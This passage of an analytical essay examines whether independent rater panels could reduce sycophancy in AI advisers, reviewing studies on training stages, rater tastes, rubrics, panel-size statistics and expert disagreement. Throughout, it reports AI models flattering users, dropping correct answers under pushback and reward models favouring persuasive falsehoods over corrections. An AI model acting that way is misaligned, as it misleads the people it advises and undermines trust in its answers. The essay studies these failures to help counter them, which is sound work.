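The AI judge seems a smaller worry. It agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 275 of 299 answers, and the overall margins were in the same direction with two other judges. The team concludes that the choice of raters and instructions matters, and recommends more representative pools of raters as one way to collect preferences against unwarranted agreement. That is a reasonable reading of the data, but the data don't show that the chief executive's panel would prefer the warning.

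### When both kinds of rater judge the same advice

A cleaner comparison would hold the advice fixed and change only the rater. Medicine comes closest to this, because researchers there often collect opinions from both patients and doctors.

In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues at Google tested AMIE, an AI system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors by text message. The actors then rated their own consultations, and specialist doctors who had not taken part rated the same ones. The actors preferred AMIE on 25 of 26 measures, and the specialists preferred it on 30 of 32.

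In this study, then, changing the rater would barely have changed the result. That doesn't show a panel is unnecessary, because the actors weren't ill and had no diagnosis they hoped to hear or habit they hoped to keep. In that respect they resembled HH-RLHF's workers more than real patients. The two groups of raters also answered partly different questions, and the study wasn't designed to test whether either would reward a doctor for telling patients what they wanted to hear.

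*Patients' Global Ratings of Their Health Care Are Not Associated with the Technical Quality of Their Care* (Chang, Hays and colleagues, 2006) reports a different result for real patients. The researchers asked 236 vulnerable older Americans to rate their health care overall. Separately, they used medical records and interviews to check whether each patient had received the care experts recommend for their conditions. Ratings were higher among patients whose doctors communicated well, but not among those who had received technically better care.

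This is good evidence that the person advised can miss something important that an outsider can find. It doesn't show that outsiders resist charm, because the people who checked the records were never exposed to any. They had a list of things that should have happened and looked for each one. A panel that reads the adviser's whole reply, compliments included, is more likely to be charmed. But a developer could use the same method with a panel, asking whether the adviser compared the merger's price with similar deals and whether it mentioned what would happen if the savings failed to appear, instead of asking which reply is better.

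The Berkeley students who rejudged Arena's votes also saw the same answers as the original voters, but nobody measured how agreeable those answers were. None of the studies above has all four things a direct test for sycophancy would need: people with a real decision to make, two replies that differ in candour, a panel that chooses between the same two replies, and later evidence of which reply was right.

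### How much sycophancy comes from ratings at all

Even if panels reward agreement less than the person advised does, using their ratings can only affect the part of an AI adviser's sycophancy that ratings caused or can remove. Recent work on open models suggests that much of an adviser's sycophancy has another origin.

Developers usually train an assistant in at least three stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, which produces a base model. In instruction tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to requests. Raters' choices influence the model only in the next stage, preference training. Most companies release only the finished model, so outsiders can't tell which stage produced a habit. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released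 a copy from every stage.

They gave each copy three tests. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues against it. The second measures how often it sides with the opinion of a user who has described their background and beliefs. The third measures how it gives advice, including whether it reassures people and avoids giving them direct guidance. With three models, this gives nine comparisons.

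In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterward. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it the same or lower in the other five. On the advice test, Tülu 3's score rose from 47.5% for the base model to 74.5% after instruction tuning, then fell to 73.7% after preference training.

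In its final stage of training, OLMo 3 earns reward for answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Its tendency to side with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during that stage, one of the largest late increases. Raters' taste did not cause this rise, so a panel could not have prevented it by choosing differently between answers.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, reached a more divided conclusion a month earlier. They tested 13 copies of models from five families on multiple-choice questions, and separated how strongly a user's suggestion moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer to begin with:

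$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}(s)$$

Here $\text{gap}_0$ is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested answer before the suggestion, and $\text{gap}(s)$ is the same difference afterward. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and a wrong one 10%. A user says "I think the answer is B", naming the wrong one, and the probabilities become 60% and 30%. The gap shrinks by two thirds, from about 2.08 to 0.69. The model still answers correctly, so a test that only counts changed answers would detect no sycophancy.

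Measured this way, every base model already deferred to claims in the question, and deferred more to a professor than to someone described as unreliable. But base models largely kept their answers when the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every later version dropped correct answers more often than its base model did, including versions that had been through instruction tuning but not preference training.

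The two teams disagree about base models. Yang and colleagues found that base models gave up correct answers at least as readily as their instruction-tuned versions. But Yang's team used a series of increasingly elaborate rebuttals, some with citations, while Yao and colleagues used a bare objection. A base model generates a plausible continuation of a text, and after a long argument with citations, that may well be a concession. Both teams still found plenty of sycophancy in models that had not yet been trained on raters' preferences.

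Other evidence suggests that preference training plays a larger role in sycophancy. In *Self-Augmented Preference Alignment for Sycophancy Reduction in LLMs*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2025) trained four instruction-tuned models on the same 10,000 preference pairs. All four then became more easily swayed by a user's suggested answer, whether it was right or wrong, and three more often abandoned a correct answer when challenged. Yao and colleagues also mention a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues in which giving in under challenge grew mainly during preference training. Even for the three models that Yang and colleagues studied, the preferred answers in the training data were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones.

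These open models also may not closely resemble an adviser that a company keeps training on its users' approval. They are small, and each went through a single round of preference training on a fixed set of data. The preferences came largely from AI models, not from people rating advice they had asked for. By contrast, OpenAI can train ChatGPT on new thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with every update, and the GPT-4o episode suggests that this can change a model's behaviour within one release. The results for open models are therefore weak evidence of how much sycophancy long training on the chief executive's ratings would add.

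Yang and colleagues acknowledge that companies' leading models, which had already been through preference training, wrote a sizeable share of the instruction-tuning examples. Users' preference for agreement may have shaped those models, whose answers were then used to train others. If so, an open model would look sycophantic before its own preference training, even though ratings were the original cause. A panel that rated answers for the next model would come too late to prevent this unless the developer also replaced the examples. The Meta team found that agreement also enters through the marking schemes that AI raters follow and the user profiles that an adviser reads.

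Preference training can reduce sycophancy even if it didn't cause it. In two of the three models that Yang and colleagues tested, it made the model less likely to abandon a correct answer, by more than five percentage points in each. Chen, Huang and Chen deliberately reduced sycophancy by adding 1,000 preference pairs in which a user had suggested an answer. Half the suggestions were correct and half were wrong, and the preferred reply was always the right one. The models became better at accepting good suggestions and rejecting bad ones. However, these pairs came from questions with known answers, while a panel judging the merger would have to work out for itself whether the price is too high.

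## What do outside raters like that they should not?

A panellist with no stake in the merger can still prefer mistaken praise to a correct warning because the praise is better written, sounds more confident, or repeats something the panellist already believes. An adviser trained on these preferences could end up pleasing the chief executive, even though the panellists weren't trying to please her.

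### Corrections against convincing falsehoods

An experiment on models that are now old comes close to having a panel judge flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) turned each of 266 misconceptions into a request in which a user states the belief and asks what the AI thinks. They prepared one reply that agreed with the user and argued persuasively for the belief, and another that corrected the user and explained the mistake. Five crowdworkers compared each pair of replies, giving 1,330 comparisons. The researchers expected the workers' choices to be more reliable because they were third-party raters. The workers had almost no instructions beyond picking the better reply, and they could not look anything up.

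The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by asking Claude 2, an Anthropic model, how likely each one was to be true. "Climate change is a hoax" was in the easiest group and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space" in the hardest. Workers usually chose the correction, but less often as the difficulty rose. Sharma and colleagues charted how often workers chose the false reply but didn't give exact figures. The chart's scale is marked from 0% to 40%, so workers probably chose the false reply less than half the time even at the hardest level.

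A misconception counts as hard here if it sounds true, so an outside rater may share it with the user. If a worker also thinks that the sun looks yellow from space, a false reply that confirms the user's belief will confirm the worker's too.

The test was harsher than ordinary rating in one respect. The researchers told a model to deceive people subtly, drew 4,096 versions of each false reply and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the corrections. But the hardest group includes some debatable claims, such as that processed food has made human diets worse. A worker who sided with the user on one of those wasn't clearly wrong.

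Sharma and colleagues also scored the replies with the reward model that Anthropic had built partly from human ratings of helpfulness and used in training Claude 2. At the hardest level, it scored the false reply above the explained correction 45% of the time. When the correction was a bare sentence such as "I don't think that's right", it scored the false reply higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. A bare sentence gives no reasons, so the 95% may reflect a preference for fuller answers as much as for agreement. The result still suggests that the chief executive's adviser would have to explain a warning about the price for it to score well.

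The researchers then had a model with instructions to flatter write 4,096 replies to each misconception, and this reward model picked one. This reduced sycophancy overall, but for the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the chosen replies were still sycophantic. A judge that picked a truthful reply whenever there was one would have left about 25%. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model chose a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available. The reward model predicts ratings, and nobody tested whether a human panel would have chosen better from the same replies.

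### Smaller effects in ordinary ratings

Few answers in ordinary preference data are deliberately deceptive, and the pull towards flattery is weaker there. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers raters preferred with those they rejected. (Some of the same researchers ran the experiments on Reddit disputes.) An AI judge checked each answer for three habits: validating the user's feelings or perspective, being indirect instead of giving clear guidance, and accepting the user's framing without question. The study covered 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets and 10,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF.

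| Habit | Advice requests: preferred answers | Advice requests: rejected answers | HH-RLHF: preferred answers | HH-RLHF: rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant but small, like the overall margins the Meta team found. They could still add up over many rounds of training. The last row is worrying in a different way, because raters neither rewarded nor punished an answer for accepting a doubtful premise. If the chief executive asks how to announce savings from the merger that are unlikely to appear, an adviser that helps with the announcement would be rated no lower for leaving out the doubt.

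These figures are little evidence of what outsiders in particular like. Two of the three advice datasets, LMSys and PRISM, mostly record people judging answers to their own questions, and an AI model rated the third, UltraFeedback. Yang and colleagues offer a hint about outsiders' votes. They measured how strongly various training texts activated a pattern inside each model that is associated with siding with a user's opinion. The Stanford Human Preferences data, which record Reddit readers' votes on replies to other people's posts, scored lower than both the instruction-tuning data and the preference data of all three model families. But people wrote those replies, so the low score may reflect the writers' bluntness more than the voters' judgment.

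People seem to be blunter than AI models when they write advice. In *ELEPHANT*, human replies to open requests for advice validated the person 22% of the time, compared with 72% for the models. Cheng and colleagues used this difference to build preference data without asking anyone which answer they liked. They labelled a model's validating answer as preferred where the human reply had validated the person, and its non-validating answer as preferred where the human reply had not. They then trained a small Llama model on these pairs. It validated people 59 percentage points more often than human writers did before training, and 12 points less often afterwards. The same method failed for framing, where the model's excess over human writers stayed at about 30 points.

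A developer could borrow the idea by asking panellists to write the advice they would give the chief executive, and rewarding answers that take the same position. This would avoid some of the tastes that influence people when they compare two polished answers. But it would cost more per item and carry over the panellists' bluntness even where some reassurance was right.

### Enthusiasm, warmth and confidence

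Outside raters don't dislike all the behaviours that make up sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 877 people across three studies, each of whom read a conversation between a chatbot and someone else and then rated the chatbot. The resulting scale has eight items in three groups: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's view and not questioning their assumptions), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please), and excitement (enthusiasm about the conversation).

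Readers easily spotted sycophancy when the researchers had told the chatbot to flatter, but they did not always dislike it. In the second study, they rated these chatbots 4.09 out of 5 on the whole scale, compared with 2.70 for chatbots told to challenge the user. The table gives correlations between each part of the scale and readers' opinions of the chatbot, from the second study and then the third. A positive number means readers who saw more of the behaviour also thought better of the chatbot.

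| Behaviour | Trust | Quality of information | Wish to use it | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.08, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.07 | 0.34, 0.34 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.27, −0.33 | −0.18, −0.23 | 0.09, −0.06 |
| Excitement | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.29, 0.32 | 0.45, 0.45 |

A panel with these tastes would discourage grovelling and encourage enthusiasm. It would do little to encourage or discourage uncritical agreement, the behaviour that matters most for the chief executive. Her adviser might stop calling her brilliant but still agree uncritically that the merger is sound.

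These are correlations, and the causation may partly run in reverse, since a reader who likes a chatbot for other reasons may see more enthusiasm in it. Each reader saw only one conversation, so none chose between two answers. Still, the pattern held in two separate samples, and it fits the *ELEPHANT* finding that raters don't penalise answers for accepting the user's premise.

AI raters may not make these distinctions. Rehani and colleagues had three AI models apply the scale to 838 conversations, including those that people had rated. Human readers in the second study saw only slightly more excitement in the flattering chatbots than in the challenging ones (3.93 against 3.51). GPT-4 saw a much larger difference (4.92 against 2.76), and the other two models showed a similar pattern. If a developer told such raters to mark down sycophancy, they might mark down ordinary enthusiasm too. The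 researchers did not ask the AI models which chatbots they preferred.

Warmth is a harder case than enthusiasm because people have good reasons to want it. Readers who saw more uncritical agreement also saw more empathy, perhaps because agreeing with someone is an easy way to seem understanding. Rehani and colleagues cite other work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warm made them substantially more sycophantic, especially when users expressed vulnerability. A panel that rewards warmth for its own sake could therefore bring back some of the uncritical agreement the developer hired it to remove.

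Raters also like answers that sound authoritative. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF in terms of 23 features, and estimated how much each feature raised the chance that a rater would prefer an answer, with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs had the largest effect, followed by an authoritative tone and then empathy, while truthfulness ranked fifth. No feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points, and in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone had a larger effect than matching the user's beliefs. These were formally first-party ratings, but there is no obvious reason why a confident tone wouldn't sway outsiders too. A preference for confidence would count against an honest warning about the merger, which might have to say that the price is too high only if the savings fall short.

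The evidence on length is weaker. In the same analysis, conciseness ranked third from the bottom, so raters gave little credit for brevity. But the analysis held informativeness equal, and longer answers often win because they contain more information. The reward model may have scored bare corrections lower because they were short or because they contained less information.

Raters' own opinions affect their judgements too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews earlier studies which found that people's beliefs and identities influenced which remarks they labelled toxic, and that language datasets matched the views of Western, college-educated and younger people better than those of others. A varied panel reduces the effect of opinions on which its members differ, but not of opinions that nearly all of them share, such as admiration for bold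 executives.

### Tired and distressed raters

The tastes described so far are fairly stable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that a rater's judgement may also change with working conditions. Someone who has spent weeks reading about abuse or self-harm might start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and postpone any advice. If a company's raters work the same schedule and read the same distressing material, many might shift this way at once.

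This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful text, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. They predict that a rater's preference for validating answers will grow with exposure, most strongly for requests about distress or loneliness and least for neutral questions. A developer with timestamps and rater identities could check whether choices drift during a shift or change when the share of distressing requests rises. If choices stay stable after allowing for the topic, the model and the rating instructions, the hypothesis loses much of its support.

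Their arithmetic shows why even a modest shift could matter. Suppose that raters make 20% of comparisons under strain, and that strain raises the chance of choosing the more validating answer by 15 percentage points. Across all comparisons the shift is

$$0.20 \times 0.15 = 0.03$$

Raters who would have split 50–50 between two answers now split 53–47 in favor of the validating one. The formula that turns preferences into scores puts that answer about 0.12 ahead. In theory, training then multiplies the odds of giving it by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a weight of 0.1, the odds rise about 3.3 times, so an adviser that would have given the two answers equally often gives the validating one about 77% of the time. Real training does not reach this optimum exactly, and the 20% and 15 points are illustrations, not measurements.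 The same calculation applies to any small preference that raters share, whatever its cause. An adviser may also find and exploit such preferences by itself.

### Instructions that ask for flattery

A developer can try to control raters' tastes with a rubric, a written set of criteria for marking answers. But the rubric can reintroduce flattery if its author describes a good quality in terms of agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested this with AI raters, not a human panel.

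The Meta team began with 3,602 values that AI assistants express in real conversations, such as supportiveness and empathy. It chose 20 of these because they seemed likely to make an AI rater favour sycophantic answers. It then asked Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, to write a rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics rewarded sycophancy almost openly. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded those that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

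Each value also had a paired rubric that suppressed it by favouring its opposite. The team trained 40 copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, each on one rubric, with an AI rater scoring the answers. It then tested every copy on the same 3,328 messages and counted inappropriate agreement, meaning failure to challenge a claim that needed challenging. The rate averaged 39.88% for copies trained on rubrics that stressed a value and 36.93% for those trained on rubrics that suppressed one, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. Stressing the value gave the higher rate for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points.

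A neutral rubric gave 37.89%, so about two of the three points come from stressing the values and one from suppressing them. The effect is small for a model that already agreed inappropriately more than a third of the time. But it was still growing when the experiment ended, from 0.34 points after 10 training steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 at the end, after 1,000.

When the team tried 20 randomly chosen values, stressing them raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can encourage flattery, but not that rubrics usually do. A larger model might respond differently.

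Instructions can also make a rater less inclined to favour sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues altered the reward model's input by adding an exchange in which the user asked for accurate answers regardless of the user's own beliefs. The reward model then picked fewer sycophantic replies from the same pool. For the merger, panellists could use a rubric that scores the adviser on whether it tested the chief executive's assumptions, instead of whether it supported her. Human panellists might follow such wording less literally than an AI rater does, and none of these experiments tested them.

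### What a larger panel can average away

Hiring more raters helps with some of these problems and not with others. Suppose that a rater's score for an answer has three parts:

$$\text{rating} = \text{quality} + \text{shared bias} + \text{individual noise}$$

Individual noise is whatever differs from one rater to the next, such as a moment's inattention. Averaging many ratings shrinks this noise towards zero but does not reduce a bias the raters share.

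If the honest warning to the chief executive is worth 5 and the flattering answer is worth 4, but every rater gives the flattering answer 1.5 extra points for pleasantness, the flattering answer averages 5.5 and wins. Random noise in the ratings will sometimes lead a small panel to choose the warning, but in a larger panel the noise tends to average out. The table shows how often the panel's average would favour the warning if each rating contained independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points.

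| Number of raters | Warning wins, no shared bias | Warning wins, 1.5 points of shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 43% |
| 25 | 96% | 19% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 4% |

If raters share the bias, adding more of them makes the panel almost certain to choose the wrong answer, when it would otherwise become almost certain to choose the right one. The developer may then take the panel's consistency as a sign of quality.

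A biased panel can still be better than the chief executive. If she would add 3 points for praise and the panel would add 1.5, replacing her ratings with the panel's would correct the choice when the warning is between 1.5 and 3 points better than the praise. If the warning is better by less than 1.5 points, both would wrongly choose the praise, and if it is better by more than 3, both would choose the warning.

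This assumes that panellists can see how good each answer is. If they notice only half the difference in quality, a warning that is 2 points better will look 1 point better and lose to the praise. Sharma and colleagues' workers may have had this problem with the hardest misconceptions. Giving panellists expertise or time to check the facts addresses this part of the problem, while adding more panellists doesn't, though experts may also disagree with one another.

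Raters can also make errors together without always leaning the same way. Several panellists might have read the same misleading article about the industry, which would push their ratings up on one question and down on another. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of $r$, then $m$ raters carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

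For 25 raters and a correlation $r$ of 0.3, the effective number of raters is 25 divided by 8.2, or about 3. Increasing the panel to a thousand would add little, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is 3.3 here.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say nobody has directly measured this correlation among people who rate chatbots. They work through an example with 1,000 raters in groups of 200, where errors have a correlation of 0.1 within a group and none between groups. The average of those 1,000 ratings is only as precise as an average from about 48 independent raters. With 50 groups of 20, it would be as precise as an average from about 345. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore do better to recruit a few people from each of many employers, countries and professions than a large team from one contractor. That improves precision, but it removes a bias only if the groups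 don't all share it.

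## How far do experts agree about what good advice is?

Averaging ratings makes most sense if each answer has a true quality that every rater is trying to estimate. But even careful, well-informed experts may disagree about what that quality is. If they do, a developer who hires a panel of merger specialists must still decide whose idea of good advice the chief executive's adviser should learn. Most of the studies that measure this disagreement in detail come from medicine and mental health, so they are only an indirect guide to advice about mergers.

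### Reading an agreement figure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped change how ChatGPT answers people in distress. They wrote ideal answers, analysed the model's answers, rated their safety or gave general guidance. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to hard cases involving psychosis or mania, suicide or self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

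Members of this human panel agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when they scored answers as desirable or undesirable, which OpenAI called fair. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT agreed 73% of the time, but we can't compare the two figures without knowing how often each group would have agreed by chance.

Suppose that two raters each call 80% of answers acceptable but pick them at random. Both will accept 64% of the answers (0.8 × 0.8) and both will reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree on 68% without having read anything. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of inter-rater reliability, corrects for this:

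$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If each rater accepts 80% of answers, chance agreement is 68%. Observed agreement of 74%, the middle of OpenAI's range, then gives a kappa of 0.06 divided by 0.32, or about 0.19. If each rater accepts only half the answers, chance agreement falls to 50% and the same 74% gives a kappa of 0.48. OpenAI did not publish the share of answers its clinicians accepted, so the 50% and 80% in the table are illustrations.

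| Observed agreement | Kappa if raters accept 50% | Kappa if raters accept 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 74% | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 77% | 0.54 | 0.28 |

An overall agreement of 74% can hide how little two raters agree about which answers are bad. If each accepts 80 answers out of 100 and they agree on 74, they both accept 67, both reject 7 and split on the other 26. So of the 20 answers that one rater rejects, the other rejects only 7. If each accepted 50 and they still agreed on 74, the other would reject 37 of the 50 that one rater rejects. The difference matters to a developer who wants to train flattery out of an adviser, because that training depends on the rejections.

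Kappa can also mislead, because it can be low even when raters seldom disagree. This happens when nearly every answer passes, so a low kappa may only mean that the panel saw few bad answers. For this reason, *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that summarise medical evidence, reports two other statistics beside kappa. To interpret a panel's agreement, a reader needs kappa, the raw percentage agreement and the share of answers that raters accepted.

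Consistent raters can also be wrong, for example when they share a bias, and their ratings may not match the experience of the person seeking support. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts judged 200 text conversations more consistently than crowdworkers did, and pooling the crowdworkers' ratings did not make them as consistent as the experts'. Yet the study found some evidence that the crowdworkers' ratings were closer than the experts' to how much empathy people seeking support felt they had received.

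### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at why experts disagree. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from suicidal thoughts to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and collected 90 answers from each of four models: GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists, who did not know which model had written which answer, rated all 360 on eight factors, using a five-point scale on which 5 was best. Beforehand, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales together and discussing practice ratings.

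The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, which suits ratings on a scale. It gives the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between answers}}{\text{variance between answers} + \text{variance between raters} + \text{remaining variance}}$$

An ICC of 1 would mean that the psychiatrists all gave the same score to any given answer. Under the guidelines the researchers followed, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and all eight factors fell below that. Pooled across factors, the ICC was 0.27. The table lists each factor's ICC and each psychiatrist's average score.

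| Factor | ICC | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
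| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, or how clearly an answer explained the limits of an AI and when to see a professional. Rater A's average was 1.69 points above Rater C's. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance-level agreement, was −0.20 for this factor. A negative value means that scores for the same answer differed more than scores picked at random from all the answers, which can happen when raters apply consistently different standards, as these did. Rater C gave 92% of the answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4.

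In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. Rater A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed those that avoided active harm. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and failed a safe answer if it was cold enough to make the person close the chat. Rater C stressed culture and circumstances. Since an AI has little information about either, Rater C gave high marks for boundaries only when an answer stated that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied on boundaries if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

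Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold incompatible clinical philosophies, which more training or discussion could not reconcile. The boundaries scores fit that conclusion well, though the rubric may also have caused some of the disagreement. Its boundaries scale combined a statement about the AI's role with advice to see a professional, so an answer with only one of these had no obvious score. If the two had been scored separately, Raters A and C might have agreed on what the answer contained and disagreed only about how much a missing disclaimer matters.

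For the other factors, the low ICCs may exaggerate the disagreement. Most average scores were close to 4, and a typical rating was about half a point from the three raters' average. When answers vary little in quality, even small differences between raters produce a low ICC. The statistic also counts differences in strictness as disagreement, though a strict psychiatrist and a lenient one can score an answer differently and still agree that it is better than another. Preference data record only which answer is better. Jafari and colleagues did not ask for such comparisons, so nobody knows how often these three would have preferred the same answer.

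The paper emphasises that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could be fatal. Ratings differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.60 points for answers about either suicidal thoughts or hallucinations, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, but it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Still, these experts did not agree more when the stakes were higher.

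The harm scores are harder to interpret. On the scale Jafari and colleagues printed, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so Rater C's high scores would mean that this psychiatrist found the answers safer than the other two raters did, but also less empathetic. Someone could reasonably hold that view, but Jafari and colleagues take the high scores to mean that Rater C saw the most danger in the answers.

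The study shows that qualified specialists can share a rubric and training session and still judge the same answers by different standards. But three raters, all trained in the United States, are too few to show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists, or whether Rater C's strictness reflects a school of thought or is particular to one person. Because none of them rated the same answer twice, the study also can't separate disagreement between psychiatrists from each one's own inconsistency.

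The researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists who attended their talk at the American Psychiatric Association's annual meeting. The psychiatrists split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, according to *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). This makes it less likely that the original three psychiatrists were just unusual. But the article gives no percentages, and the poll does not show why the psychiatrists disagreed.

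A larger panel would at least give a steadier average. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises the pooled reliability from 0.27 to 0.53, and the same formula gives 0.80 for about 11 similar raters. Jafari objects that even 1,000 experts would not get a developer to the truth, because averaging would still blend their different standards into one that no single expert holds.

### Panels that agreed better

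Clinicians can agree much more closely than this, even about suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues set out to validate VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Six clinicians judged 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and AI-generated users, with three assigned to each conversation. The clinicians' alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.15 for the pooled ratings of Jafari's psychiatrists.

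The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it had named a 24-hour crisis service. These items determined whether each of five aspects of safety was rated best practice, suboptimal, potentially harmful or not relevant. The clinicians had trained on the form beforehand, and the researchers checked their agreement and gave general feedback after every 30 conversations.

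The VERA-MH rubric also specified in advance how to rate the issue that divided Raters A and C. Clinicians were supposed to mark a chatbot's failure to remind the user that it is an AI as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, however serious they privately thought it was. The 0.77 therefore measures how consistently clinicians applied the rubric and doesn't show whether they would have written the same one.

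There are other reasons to be careful with this figure. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that employed the researchers, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared workplace culture may have inflated agreement. The conversations also varied widely in quality, with about a third of ratings being best practice and a quarter potentially harmful. High reliability is easier to achieve with that much variation than when most answers score about 4 out of 5. Even so, all three clinicians agreed on only 336 of 450 ratings. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between best practice and potentially harmful. The form made such splits more likely because the most serious problem a clinician ticked determined the whole rating.

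Experts don't always agree closely, even on narrow questions. In HealthBench, an OpenAI test built on 5,000 health conversations, physicians wrote criteria for a good answer, such as whether it refers an emergency to urgent care, and other physicians judged whether answers met them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians. Each case was one answer judged against one criterion, usually by two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

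Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree about 65% of the time by chance. They actually agreed 77.5% of the time, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.36 if we treat every case as having two raters. The physicians were therefore only moderately better than chance at identifying the same failures.

These physicians disagreed in a different way from Jafari's psychiatrists. Differences in their general strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while 82% was specific to the case or random. Specific criteria may have removed much of the steady difference in standards that separated Raters A and C, but physicians still disagreed about whether a particular answer met a particular criterion. Such disagreements may arise when an answer leaves something implicit. When two groups of physicians applied the same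 rubrics to AI models' answers in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, the hard cases were often plausible answers that didn't spell something out, such as when a symptom becomes an emergency. If a rubric asked whether the chief executive's adviser had warned about the price, panellists might similarly disagree over an answer that only hinted at it.

OpenAI has since expanded its work with physicians, who have reviewed more than 700,000 answers, according to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). The document lists HealthBench Professional, another test with physician-written rubrics, among its measures. It also reports that a panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those written by other physicians. But it gives no agreement figures, so readers can't tell whether nearly all the panellists thought so or only a little over half.

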